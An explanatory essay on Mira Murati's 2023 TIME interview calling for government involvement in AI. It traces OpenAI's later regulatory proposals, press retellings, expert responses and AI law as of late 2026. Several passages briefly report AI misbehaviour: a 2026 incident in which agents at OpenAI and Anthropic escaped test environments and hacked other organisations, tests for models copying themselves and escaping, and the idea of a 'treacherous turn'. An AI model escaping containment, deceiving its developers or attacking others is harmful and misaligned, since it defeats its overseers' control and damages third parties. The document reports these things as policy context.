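# Mira Murati's 2023 TIME interview on regulating AI

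## What Murati said in the interview

*The Creator of ChatGPT Thinks AI Should Be Regulated* is a short interview with Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI, the company that made ChatGPT. TIME published it on 5 February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT's release. Most of it covers how the chatbot works, what it gets wrong and how it might help schools. Two answers near the end, totalling fewer than eighty words, directly address the role of governments.

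### Murati, OpenAI and ChatGPT in early 2023

Murati joined OpenAI in 2018, when it was still a nonprofit research lab, after several years at Tesla and some time working in augmented and virtual reality. In May 2022, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2022), announced her promotion to chief technology officer in *OpenAI leadership team update*. By then she had led research, product and partnerships for eighteen months, and Altman credited her with bringing the three together to release DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. By April 2023 she was running the research, product and safety teams, according to an Associated Press interview that SecurityWeek reprinted as *Insider Q&A*.

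"Creator of ChatGPT" is therefore a loose title. TIME's introduction more exactly describes Murati as leading the teams behind the chatbot. When OpenAI (2022) announced ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, it thanked more than eighty people by name. The list doesn't reflect seniority, since it omits both Murati and Altman, but it gives an idea of how many people worked on the chatbot.

ChatGPT is a large language model, a neural network trained on text to predict the next word and then trained further to be good at conversation. OpenAI started from a model in its GPT-3.5 series. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and then ranked alternative replies to the same message. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model that scores replies, and finally adjusted ChatGPT to favor replies that score well. It released ChatGPT for free as a "research preview"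 to gather feedback. Within about two months ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users, reaching that number faster than TikTok or Instagram had, according to UBS analysts cited by Mollman (2023) in the Fortune article *ChatGPT must be regulated and A.I. ‘can be used by bad actors,’*.

TIME's introduction described OpenAI as a small, suddenly famous company with 375 employees, little revenue and a valuation of roughly $30 billion. The valuation probably comes from a Wall Street Journal report, relayed by BNN Bloomberg (2023), of talks on a share sale that would value OpenAI at about $29 billion. TIME also wrote that Microsoft had announced a $10 billion investment, which is not quite right. OpenAI's (2023) announcement on 23 January described a "multi-year, multi-billion dollar investment" without giving a sum, and DW's *Microsoft makes major investment in ChatGPT-creator OpenAI* (2023) noted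 that Microsoft did not disclose one either. The $10 billion figure came from Bloomberg News, which, as GeekWire reported, relied on a person familiar with the discussions.

TIME also mentioned that Google had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT's threat to its search business and that some schools were banning the chatbot. New York City had blocked it, and Los Angeles and Baltimore had followed, according to Chalkbeat's *New York City schools blocked ChatGPT*.

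Few laws covered any of this at the time. The European Union's AI Act, which sets duties according to how risky an AI system is, was still a draft. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* shows that the member states settled their negotiating position on 6 December 2022 and reached a deal with the European Parliament only a year later. In the United States, the Congressional Research Service report *Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023) found that even in August 2023 the country had "yet to enact legislation to broadly regulate AI". Existing federal AI laws dealt mainly with research, coordination and the government's own use of AI.

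### The answers in order

John Simons conducted the interview for the Leadership Brief, TIME's weekly newsletter of conversations with chief executives and other business decision-makers. Mollman, writing on Sunday 5 February, reported that it was published that day. The interview also ran in print in the 13–20 February double issue as Simons's *Keeping AI in Check* (2023), with the same introduction and the subheading "Why ChatGPT's creator is pro-regulation".

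Simons opened by congratulating Murati on ChatGPT, which had just passed a US medical-licensing exam, a Wharton MBA exam and four law-school exams, and asked whether it felt like having a brilliant child. Murati replied that OpenAI had not expected so much excitement and had felt "some trepidation" about the release. She was curious to see where the chatbot would become useful to people and not just a novelty.

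Murati gave no reason for the trepidation. In a conversation that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published after the TIME interview, she recalled that in the week before the release "we were worried that it wasn't good enough", which suggests a concern about quality. OpenAI may also have feared causing harm, as readers who start from the headline will probably assume, but the TIME answer alone is not evidence of that.

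For the next question Simons had asked ChatGPT to suggest something, and it proposed asking about its own limitations. Murati named the one it shares with the language models underneath it: it may make up facts. Simons remarked that it does so very confidently, and Murati agreed that this was a core challenge. OpenAI had said as much at the release and had explained why the fault was hard to remove:

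- The stage of training that rewards good replies had no source of truth to check them against.
- Training the model to be more cautious made it refuse questions that it could answer correctly.
- Imitating human answers misled it, because the right reply depends on what the model knows, and the person writing the example knows different things.

Murati's partial remedy was dialogue. She said OpenAI chose a conversational format because a user who doubts an answer can challenge it, and the model can then reconsider, much as a person would. This seems right, but it helps only users who already have some reason to doubt the answer, and a student or patient asking about something unfamiliar often has none.

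Asked what problem ChatGPT solves, Murati did not want to answer with much confidence because the system was still at what TIME printed as the "research review stage" (presumably the "research preview" of OpenAI's announcement). She singled out personalised education as a use. Pupils in a class of thirty have different backgrounds and ways of learning but all get basically the same curriculum, she said, whereas a pupil can keep questioning a chatbot until the explanation suits them.

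Simons asked Murati whether she was surprised that some schools were banning ChatGPT. She replied that OpenAI was working toward "general intelligence" and doing so safely, but that once many people with different expertise use a technology, they will surprise its makers in good ways and bad. She did not comment on the bans themselves. That is a pity, because BNN Bloomberg reported that New York City's stated reasons included concerns about the accuracy of ChatGPT's content, a weakness Murati had just conceded.

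Asked about misgivings, Murati said this was a moment when people still had agency in how AI shapes society. The first hard problem she listed was technical alignment, which means getting a model to do what its makers want and making sure that it follows human intentions and serves humanity. She also raised ethical and philosophical questions and questions about AI's effect on society. She wanted other voices on these, and named philosophers, social scientists, artists and people from the humanities, but did not yet mention governments.

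Simons asked Murati which key ethical question was still open. She answered that AI can be misused, or used by "bad actors", and that this raises the problem of how to govern its use globally and in line with human values. She gave no example of misuse. Simons then asked whether companies like OpenAI should handle such matters or governments should help create regulations. Murati said companies should bring AI into public consciousness in a controlled and responsible way. But she added that OpenAI was "a small group of people" and needed far more input from outside, "definitely regulators and governments and everyone else". OpenAI was small relative to its reach, with 375 employees and a product used by 100 million people.

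Simons also said that people always fear government involvement will slow innovation, and asked whether it was too early for policymakers and regulators to get involved. "It's not too early," Murati replied, adding that everyone should start getting involved, given the impact these technologies would have.

### The headline and the answers

Much of the interview's reputation rests on words that Murati did not use, at least in print. The main phrases sort as follows.

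| Phrase | Where it stands | Whose words |
|---|---|---|
| "AI Should Be Regulated" | Headline | TIME |
| "time to move toward regulating AI" | Introduction | TIME |
| "get involved in creating regulations" | Question about companies and governments | Simons |
| "govern the use of this technology globally" | Answer on the key ethical question | Murati |
| "definitely regulators and governments and everyone else" | Answer about companies and governments | Murati |
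| "It's not too early" | Answer about timing | Murati |

Murati never uses the words "regulate" or "regulation" in her printed answers, though she does mention "regulators". The printed answers are the only evidence available, and she may have said more to Simons than TIME published. Magazines usually trim interviews, and one answer here begins with a word in square brackets, so an editor did change the text.

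Murati's explicit claims in the interview were fairly modest. She said that AI can be misused and that someone has to work out how to govern its use. She also said that OpenAI needs input from regulators, governments and others, and that it was time for them to get involved.

Murati's remarks also imply that she was open to some regulation. Simons had asked about "creating regulations", and she did not object or change the subject. She was also the first of the two to mention regulators, whose job is to make and enforce rules, and she had raised the problem of governing AI before Simons mentioned governments. It would be a strain to read her as wanting regulators involved but opposing any regulation.

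On the other hand, Murati asked governments for "input", and she asked "everyone else" for it too. The public does not write regulations, and neither do the philosophers and artists she mentioned in an earlier answer, who would contribute advice. If governments contributed in the same way, OpenAI would consult them and then decide for itself, without being bound by law. "Get involved", a phrase Simons used before Murati did, is also vague. It could mean funding research, calling companies to a meeting, or publishing guidance, as the US standards agency NIST had done on 26 January 2023 with a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Only binding rules would be regulation in the sense of the headline.

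Murati appears to have welcomed government involvement, which in context would naturally include regulation, without asking for any particular rule.

Murati named no agency, law, licence, test or penalty. She did not mention the AI Act, although the European Parliament was working on its version at the time. She wanted governance to be global but did not say who would carry it out. Simons's last question on regulation raised the concern that government involvement might slow innovation. Murati answered the part about timing but left unclear whether she shared that concern or how much delay OpenAI would accept.

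Murati spoke of governing the *use* of AI, and the danger she had in mind was misuse. In the later a16z conversation, she distinguished misuse from alignment. By alignment she generally meant that a model does what its user intends, and by misuse that a user deliberately tries to get harmful output from it. A law against misuse could be aimed mainly at users, while a law about how companies train and test their models before release would apply to OpenAI. Her TIME answers are compatible with either kind of law, or both, and don't show which she would have accepted.

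The headline could still be accurate as a report of Murati's opinion. When the Associated Press asked her in April 2023 whether such systems should be regulated, she answered "Yeah, absolutely", according to the text SecurityWeek reprinted. That is the statement to quote for the view TIME's headline had attributed to her eleven weeks earlier.

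## The case Murati and OpenAI made for involving governments

Murati gave TIME her conclusions but few reasons. OpenAI supplied more of them over the next four months, in blog posts and in testimony to the US Senate. Put together, these statements make a better argument than any one of them does alone:

1. AI will affect almost everyone.
2. The few people who run one AI company don't know enough to decide for everyone how it should work, and nobody has given them the authority to.
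3. If companies release AI gradually and under control, society can learn what it does while mistakes are still cheap.
4. Governments should therefore get involved now, while they can still act on what society learns.

### Testing the argument

AI's wide impact does not by itself justify special rules. The internet also affects almost everyone, and governments handle much of it with general laws on fraud, privacy and competition. Altman and his OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever made the same comparison in the company's post *Governance of superintelligence* (22 May 2023), calling the risks of existing systems "commensurate with other Internet technologies". The case for special rules therefore needs some harm that ordinary law would handle badly. In February, Murati pointed to misuse, but by May OpenAI was thinking mainly of systems that did not yet exist.

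The claim about the company's limits is that it lacks both knowledge and authority, and the two support different remedies. OpenAI conceded in its post *Our approach to AI safety* (5 April 2023) that no amount of testing would predict all the ways people use or abuse a system. Teachers and doctors know things about their own fields that OpenAI doesn't, but OpenAI could consult them without any new law. OpenAI also knows far more about its own models than a regulator does. Ignorance on both sides is a reason for companies to consult outsiders and for governments to demand information from companies, but it is a weaker reason for governments to take over the decisions.

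A company can't gain authority it lacks by consulting more people. OpenAI came close to admitting this eleven days after the interview, in *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023). It wanted users to be able to customise ChatGPT within "limits defined by society", and wrote that setting all those limits alone would break its charter's promise to "avoid undue concentration of power". This is the best part of the case for involving governments. Yet OpenAI proposed public consultation, outside testers and perhaps outside audits, all of which it would arrange itself. In May it added grants for experiments in democratic decision-making. *Democratic inputs to AI* said that the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight", but OpenAI did not agree to be bound by the experiments' results.

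Governments have only part of the missing authority, because the US Congress does not represent ChatGPT's users in India or Kenya. This lends some support to Murati's wish for global governance.

The claim about gradual release is the most important part of the case and the easiest to dispute. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published on 24 February, Altman argued that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans, gives people and policymakers time to understand these systems, adapt the economy and "put regulation in place". The release of ChatGPT partly supports his argument. Senators were questioning him about AI rules less than six months later, which an unreleased prototype would hardly have prompted.

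OpenAI ran ChatGPT on its own service, so it could watch for misuse and change or withdraw the model, but it could not control how fast people adopted the chatbot or how rivals reacted. Murati told Robison and Lev-Ram (2023), in Fortune's *Who is Mira Murati?*, that OpenAI had prepared for a significant launch, but the preparations "became completely irrelevant, like, a few hours later". Asked about the arms race that followed, she named "a race to the bottom on safety" as its downside. The release gave governments something to learn from, but it also spurred competitors on, which left governments less time to learn. Nobody has a good measure of which effect was larger.

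Companies can also relax their own controls. Murati said in April 2023 that OpenAI had spent six months purely on developing and deploying GPT-4 safely. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had cut safety testing from months to days. If that is right, it strengthens the case for outside rules over trusting companies to set the pace of release.

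Learning by release works best for harms that people can see and undo, such as a made-up fact in a school essay. It also assumes that each system resembles the last one enough for the lessons to carry over. OpenAI explained in a later post, *How we think about safety and alignment*, that it had once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden break but now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of systems. If that forecast is wrong, the argument for learning by release is much weaker. Even in 2023, OpenAI did not rely on this approach for the gravest dangers. Altman and his co-founders wrote that May, "Given the possibility of existential risk, we can't just be reactive."

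Early release may help governments regulate early, but it may also put a technology into wide use before they can act. David Collingridge described the general dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a new technology before they know what it will do, but by the time they know, they depend on it. Gradual release lets people learn about the effects sooner, but it also makes them dependent sooner. ChatGPT already had a mass audience by the time of the TIME interview, so Murati was calling for regulators before AGI existed but after ChatGPT was in wide use.

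Early release therefore supports early regulation only if governments can delay or change the next release. Otherwise lawmakers study each product after it has become hard to withdraw. Altman's February post favoured audits before release and public standards for pulling a model from use. These would help if someone other than the company could enforce them.

The argument for involving governments early is a good one for reporting duties and for building expertise inside government straight away, but a weaker one for detailed product rules. Altman noted that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, and a detailed law written in early 2023 would probably have fitted chatbots and little else.

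### From outside input to licences

OpenAI's requests became much more specific in the fifteen weeks after the interview.

| Date (2023) | Statement | What it asked for | Who would act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Murati in TIME | Outside input, including from regulators | Not specified |
| 16 February | Post on how AI systems should behave | Public input on ChatGPT's defaults and limits; possibly outside audits | OpenAI |
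| 24 February | Post on planning for AGI | Audits before release; public standards for halting training and for releasing or withdrawing models; government insight into large training runs | Mostly AI companies |
| 5 April | Post on OpenAI's approach to safety | Regulation to ensure rigorous safety evaluations | Governments |
| 16 May | Altman's Senate testimony | Licences, safety standards with tests, independent audits | A new US agency |
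| 22 May | Post on superintelligence | Inspections, audits, safety tests, limits on deployment | An international authority |

Altman hedged the boldest ideas in his 24 February post, writing that independent review before training and a limit on the growth of computing power "may be important" at "some point". In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared the post to a fine statement from ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. The comparison is a bit harsh, since Altman wanted audits before new releases without any such delay, but it fits the post's main weakness, which is that OpenAI would judge when that point had come.

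The April post was OpenAI's first in this series to say outright that "regulation is needed". Politics may have influenced the timing. SiliconANGLE's *Amid ‘hallucinations,’ OpenAI details how it’s striving to improve the accuracy* (2023) noted that President Biden had called on AI developers to take responsibility for the safety of their products only hours before. OpenAI still didn't say what form the regulation should take. Brockman was more specific around the same time, when, according to Analytics India Magazine, he wanted developers to report powerful training runs to governments and testing for dangerous capabilities to be compulsory.

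On 16 May Altman testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. When Senator John Kennedy asked what rules he would write, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He suggested that the threshold could be the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or to help create novel biological agents. He also wanted safety standards built around tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers, with independent experts auditing whether models met the standards. The licensing proposal went well beyond what Murati had asked for in TIME, since an agency that revokes a licence can stop a company from operating.

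Six days later Altman, Brockman and Sutskever proposed an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, to oversee "superintelligence", meaning systems far more capable than AGI. Companies could first adopt some of its requirements voluntarily, and individual countries could then enforce them. The new agency would focus on existential risk and let each country decide what an AI may say. Altman had mentioned the atomic agency to the Senate, but the licensing body he described in most detail there was American. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* nevertheless presented the proposal as a repeat of his request to the Senate.

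As OpenAI's requests became more specific, they also applied less to ChatGPT. The May post proposed exempting models below "a significant capability threshold" from "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". The exemption is defensible because licensing every small model would burden start-ups and open-source projects for little gain in safety. But it also meant that OpenAI was asking for its strictest rules on products it did not yet sell. How much those rules would restrict OpenAI depended on the threshold, for which the post gave no figure.

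*Frontier AI regulation*, a paper OpenAI posted on its website on 6 July 2023, gave some of the reasons for treating the most capable models separately. Dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is released, and it is hard to stop capabilities from spreading. The paper proposed safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what companies are building, and some means of enforcement.

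OpenAI's later statements about the role of governments have been mixed. In *Our principles* (2026), the company said it expected periods when it would have to work with governments to solve serious problems before going further. But in September, The Irish Times' *OpenAI boss ‘confident’ industry can police AI safety* (2026) reported that Altman was confident the industry could police itself, though OpenAI called for binding rules the same month.

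### Murati's own view after the interview

After answering "Yeah, absolutely" to the Associated Press on 24 April 2023, Murati continued, in SecurityWeek's text, that "these systems should be regulated" and that government regulators should be "very involved". She then turned to standards that companies agree among themselves. OpenAI had spent a couple of years working with other developers of large language models on basic safety standards for releasing them, and she thought "a lot more needs to happen". She seems to have seen these standards as a start rather than a substitute for law, though she didn't say which of them should become compulsory.

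In the same interview Murati rejected an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. She accepted some of the risks it described but did not think signing a letter was an effective way to build safety mechanisms or coordinate developers. The letter also called for dedicated regulators, audits and tracking of large training runs, much of which Altman would request within weeks. It quoted his February line about independent review at "some point" and said that point was now. The remaining disagreement between Murati and the signatories was over whether companies should stop while governments caught up. If governments need time to learn, as OpenAI argued, a pause is one way to give them that time. Murati's objection that coordination is difficult also applies to voluntary standards.

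By October 2023 Murati's worries had widened. In TIME she had singled out people misusing AI as the danger that needed governance. When Robison and Lev-Ram asked her which one or two pieces of regulation should come first, she answered that the most important thing was for people to understand the technology. She then said that AI embedded in infrastructure such as the electricity grid would need a regulatory framework, and so would models with dangerous capabilities. Here she distinguished "normal" misuse from a "treacherous turn", a term that usually means an AI system behaving well until it is strong enough to act against its overseers. She compared the stakes to nuclear weapons. Five months after Altman's testimony, she still didn't mention licences or any other particular rule.

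Murati also told Fortune that she felt "confident on the structure of our incentives" at OpenAI, where a nonprofit board governed the business. Six weeks later that board fired Altman and made her interim chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within days. Murati left in 2024 and founded Thinking Machines Lab, a rival AI developer.

Murati returned to governance on 4 June 2026, on stage with Bloomberg's Emily Chang. The News International's *Former OpenAI CTO returns after 18 months with warning for AI industry* (2026) called it her first major media appearance since leaving OpenAI. Dina's *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (2026) summarized her message as saying that the AI industry "has too few structural checks". Her own wording was slightly different in CEOInterviews' *Thinking Machines’ Murati on AI’s Next Chapter* (2026),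 a transcript of Bloomberg Live's recording. When Chang asked whether people should trust Altman, Murati did not say yes or no. She complained that people talk too much about leaders' characters and think too little about "checks and balances". Governance "should not hinge on one person", she said, because even well-intentioned people misjudge the consequences of a decision.

In both 2023 and 2026, Murati thought a few people should not settle matters for everyone, but her concerns differed. In 2023 she worried that OpenAI heard too few outside voices, and she wanted more input, including from regulators. Her concern in 2026 was that a leader could make a bad decision with nobody in a position to stop it. That calls for a check, which is stronger than input because it can block a decision. The events of November 2023 probably explain much of the change, since she had watched a board exercise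 such a check with, as she told Chang, no transition plan.

Murati had become less definite about the role of the state, though. She answered Chang's questions about character and trust by talking about institutional design, transparency and sharing tools, and named no government or regulator. Her lab's more open approach was partly meant to serve those aims, so her view of governance also favours her own company's way of working. She added that there doesn't have to be "an authority" that declares a system safe and gives it a "stamp of approval", because people could judge for themselves what works for them. She may have meant only that official approval is not enough. But the agency Altman proposed to the Senate in 2023, with its licences and safety standards, would have been roughly that kind of authority.

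## How the press and policy experts responded

### How the wording changed

News sites began retelling the interview within hours, and most made Murati sound more definite than she had been. The four accounts described here each changed something. Mollman published Fortune's account the same afternoon. Tabahriti covered the interview for Business Insider in *ChatGPT could be used by 'bad actors' and should be regulated*, and the trade press followed that week with Tech Newsday's *OpenAI CTO wants AI to be regulated, shielded from bad actors* (2023) and ETCentric's *OpenAI CTO Calls for Regulation as AI Tech Rapidly Expands* (2023).

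| Retold by | Retelling | What TIME printed |
|---|---|---|
| Mollman | ChatGPT "must be regulated" (headline) | Murati wanted input from "definitely regulators and governments and everyone else" |
| Tabahriti | "It's not too early" to regulate it | Murati said it was not too early for regulators to get involved |
| Tech Newsday | "Not too late" for stakeholders to get involved | "It's not too early" |
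| ETCentric | Murati says it's "time to move toward regulating AI" | The phrase is from TIME's introduction |

ETCentric's line is a plain misquotation. Tabahriti's change looks smaller, but it removes the vagueness of "get involved", which doesn't have to mean regulation. "Not too late" answers a worry that governments had missed their chance, which nobody had raised. Simons had asked whether they might be getting involved too soon.

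TechNewsWorld's *OpenAI Exec Admits AI Needs Regulation* departed furthest from the interview in tone. Its reporter, John Mello, wrote that Murati "conceded" the point. "Admits" and "conceded" both suggest reluctance, but her printed answer on governments shows none. Mello also paraphrased Simons's question about timing as one about whether government involvement might hamper innovation. That makes Murati's reply, "It's not too early," read as a denial that it would, which she never gave. BGR's *ChatGPT Creator Thinks AI Should Be Regulated* borrowed TIME's headline, but its text was closer to the interview, with the claim that conversations about regulation should already be happening and should include governments.

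These articles all quote the TIME interview, and none has new remarks from Murati. Tabahriti asked OpenAI for comment and got no immediate reply. Six headlines saying Murati wants regulation are therefore no better evidence of her view than TIME's own page.

Mollman explained in his first sentence why this was news: "Executives don't normally encourage more regulation of their industries." Rules usually cost a company money, so a request for them sounds more credible from an executive than from a campaigner, though less so if the company expects the rules to hurt its rivals more. Mollman also gave an example of the misuse Murati had mentioned only in general terms. BlackBerry researchers had warned that week that attackers would use ChatGPT in cyberattacks.

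Other AI companies had already asked for regulation, though. *Companies Committed to Responsible AI*, a study of such firms' promises, describes a "chorus of firms clamouring for fresh regulation" and identifies Google as the last to join. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in the Financial Times in early 2020 that there was "no question in my mind that artificial intelligence needs to be regulated", a stronger statement than any Murati made to TIME. Her request probably drew more attention because ChatGPT was famous by 2023.

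The interview drew little recorded response outside the press. *ChatGPT v Bard v Bing v Claude 2 v Aria v human-expert* (2023), a paper on how well chatbots write science, includes it in the reference list. No legislator or government is known to have answered Murati directly.

### Five replies from outside OpenAI

The five people Mello asked for comment gave the most useful response. They disagreed more about which rules AI needs, and when, than about whether it needs rules.

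Greg Sterling, co-founder of the news and analysis site Near Media, held the view closest to Murati's. He thought some regulation was probably necessary because the market gives companies incentives for abuse. But he warned that badly written rules can fail to stop any abuse, and that early or heavy ones can deprive people of the benefits of AI. He wanted governments to bring experts and industry leaders together to draft a framework for "potential future regulation", probably an international one. Such a framework would not have committed anyone to a law, and it is a fair guess at what Murati meant by getting involved.

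Jennifer Huddleston, a technology policy researcher at the libertarian Cato Institute, wanted lawmakers to check existing laws before writing new ones. She said people already benefit from AI in translation and traffic navigation, and that laws on matters such as discrimination may already address some of the harms. By that standard, anyone proposing a new law would have to name a harm that current law misses, which Murati had not done in TIME.

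Mason Kortz, who teaches at Harvard Law School's Cyberlaw Clinic, accepted much of this. No general statute covers liability for self-driving cars, he said, but after a crash the victim can still sue for negligence or under product liability law. He explained that such laws mostly work after someone has been hurt, and called them "second best" but worth having while governments develop something better. A court can compensate a person who lost a job to a biased hiring tool, but compensation is a poor remedy for a disaster that kills thousands or bankrupts the company responsible.

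Kortz also said that people should worry about "poor decisions by the people who create these things" as well as Murati's "bad actors". A law aimed only at misuse by users would not cover those decisions.

Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a research organisation in Washington, wanted governments to regulate particular uses and behaviours. He said rules for self-driving cars should differ from rules for software that writes music, and that if discrimination in hiring is illegal, it should make no difference whether a person or an AI system does it. He added that old rules can fit AI badly, as when safety law requires a steering wheel in a vehicle that will never have a driver. That example slightly weakens Huddleston's argument, because it shows that leaving existing law alone can hold back a new technology.

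Castro's approach works well for a system built for one job but less well for general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, because a fault in the underlying model can appear in every product built on it, and the regulators of schools, banks and hospitals would each have to find it separately. The British government nevertheless took a similar approach a month later. Its March 2023 white paper kept regulation focused on "the use of AI rather than the technology itself", according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of the UK's approach. Ministers feared stifling innovation, though they acknowledged that systems like ChatGPT could shift the balance.

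Mark Vena, an analyst at SmartTech Research, argued that 2023 was too early to regulate AI because government intervention "at this early stage" could stifle its benefits. He said the internet had avoided this in the 1990s because it was lightly regulated, and he cited Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online platforms from liability for what their users post.

The Section 230 example is weaker than it looks. Section 230 is itself a law, which Congress passed in 1996 when the web was only a few years old, so it shows lawmakers acting early and choosing a light rule. It also removes liability, which Huddleston and Kortz were relying on to deal with harm. A government can't leave AI to the existing courts while giving AI companies similar immunity. ChatGPT also produces its own words, while the platforms host other people's.

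Kortz answered Vena by pointing to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a new medicine in the United States. He told TechNewsWorld that critics accuse the FDA of serving the drug companies, but that people are still better off than before the agency existed, when a company could sell any product under any label. The comparison shows that an industry can survive a regulator with the power to block its products, but not that such a regulator could have worked for AI in 2023. A drug trial tests whether one product is safe and effective for one purpose, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose to test. The FDA's history is also a weak precedent for acting before harm occurs, because Congress didn't make companies show that drugs were safe before selling them until 1938, after a medicine had killed about a hundred people.

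Vena did support some rules. He would have required developers to be open about their algorithms and sources of content, with academics and businesses reviewing them. Some later laws look fairly similar.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union has the broadest powers. Its AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), providers of the most advanced models must also deal with risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks, biological incidents and loss of control.

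The Commission's AI Office can now demand information, evaluate a model directly, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). But the office's "first tool of choice" is "technical compliance dialogues", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

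The EU AI Act may soon face its first serious test. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) at OpenAI and its rival Anthropic got out of test environments and hacked other organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. The Act exempts research, and legal experts doubt that it covers incidents during testing. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* also cites a finding by the think tank Pour Demain that the office's planned staff and budget look inadequate.

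California has the main American law on frontier models, the most capable AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then convened an expert working group (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). He signed the bill's successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

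SB 53's full set of duties applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires such a developer to:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, review it every year, and justify any material change within 30 days;
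- publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from its own internal use of its models, by default every three months;
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
- give staff who work on safety an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not retaliate against those who report serious dangers.

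A risk is "catastrophic" here if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, much less than the European maximum. SB 53 requires no licence and sets no safety standard of its own. Each company decides what its framework contains, although the state can penalise it for breaking its promises.

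The reporting duty also has a gap. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. Other incidents also count, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk. But if an agent breaks into another company's computers and injures nobody, the break-in may well fall outside the duty.

California added two more laws in 2026. LaCasse (2026) reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that SB 813 directs a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess new frontier models and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. Their deadlines are 2028 and 2029.

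Congress has enacted nothing comparable. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three major proposals on frontier AI that existed by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in place.

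| Proposal | Who would test models | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | A licence before any advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, developer liability and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

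The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and it is the only one of the three proposals with a Republican backer. Its sponsors announced an outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The White House has acted without waiting for a statute. Hashim and his colleagues reported that the White House AI task force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, and they described Schiff's licensing plan as in effect formalising what the administration already does.

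### Whether 2023 was too early

Murati and Vena could both have been right, because they were partly talking about different things. She said it was not too early for governments to get involved, while he objected mainly to heavy rules on a young industry.

The record supports Murati's call for governments to get involved. The EU already had a draft law when she spoke, but the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until three and a half years later. California got a transparency law only after a failed bill, a working group and a second bill. If making law takes this long, governments that wanted rules in place by 2026 had to start by about 2023.

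Vena's worry about heavy rules has some support too. The EU wrote detailed duties for high-risk AI systems, including strict standards of transparency and human oversight, and then had to postpone them. According to Lawfare, the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 and tied it to whether technical standards were ready. The change became law in July 2026 and moved the first of these duties to December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). SB 53 was only months old when agents began causing incidents that its definitions may not cover.

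Nobody can know how strict early rules would have turned out, because the United States never tried them. AI advanced very quickly under light American regulation, as Vena would have predicted, but it might have advanced almost as quickly under a licensing regime. The hacks of 2026 are also inconclusive. They happened without a federal safety law, but a law drafted around chatbots might not have covered agents in a company's internal tests, and the EU's powers may not cover those tests even now.

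SB 53 is a middle position. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes it as starting with structured transparency to build the evidence for later regulation. This seems sensible when so little is known, and it includes part of what Vena wanted. Its weakness is that disclosing a risk doesn't stop a company from taking it.

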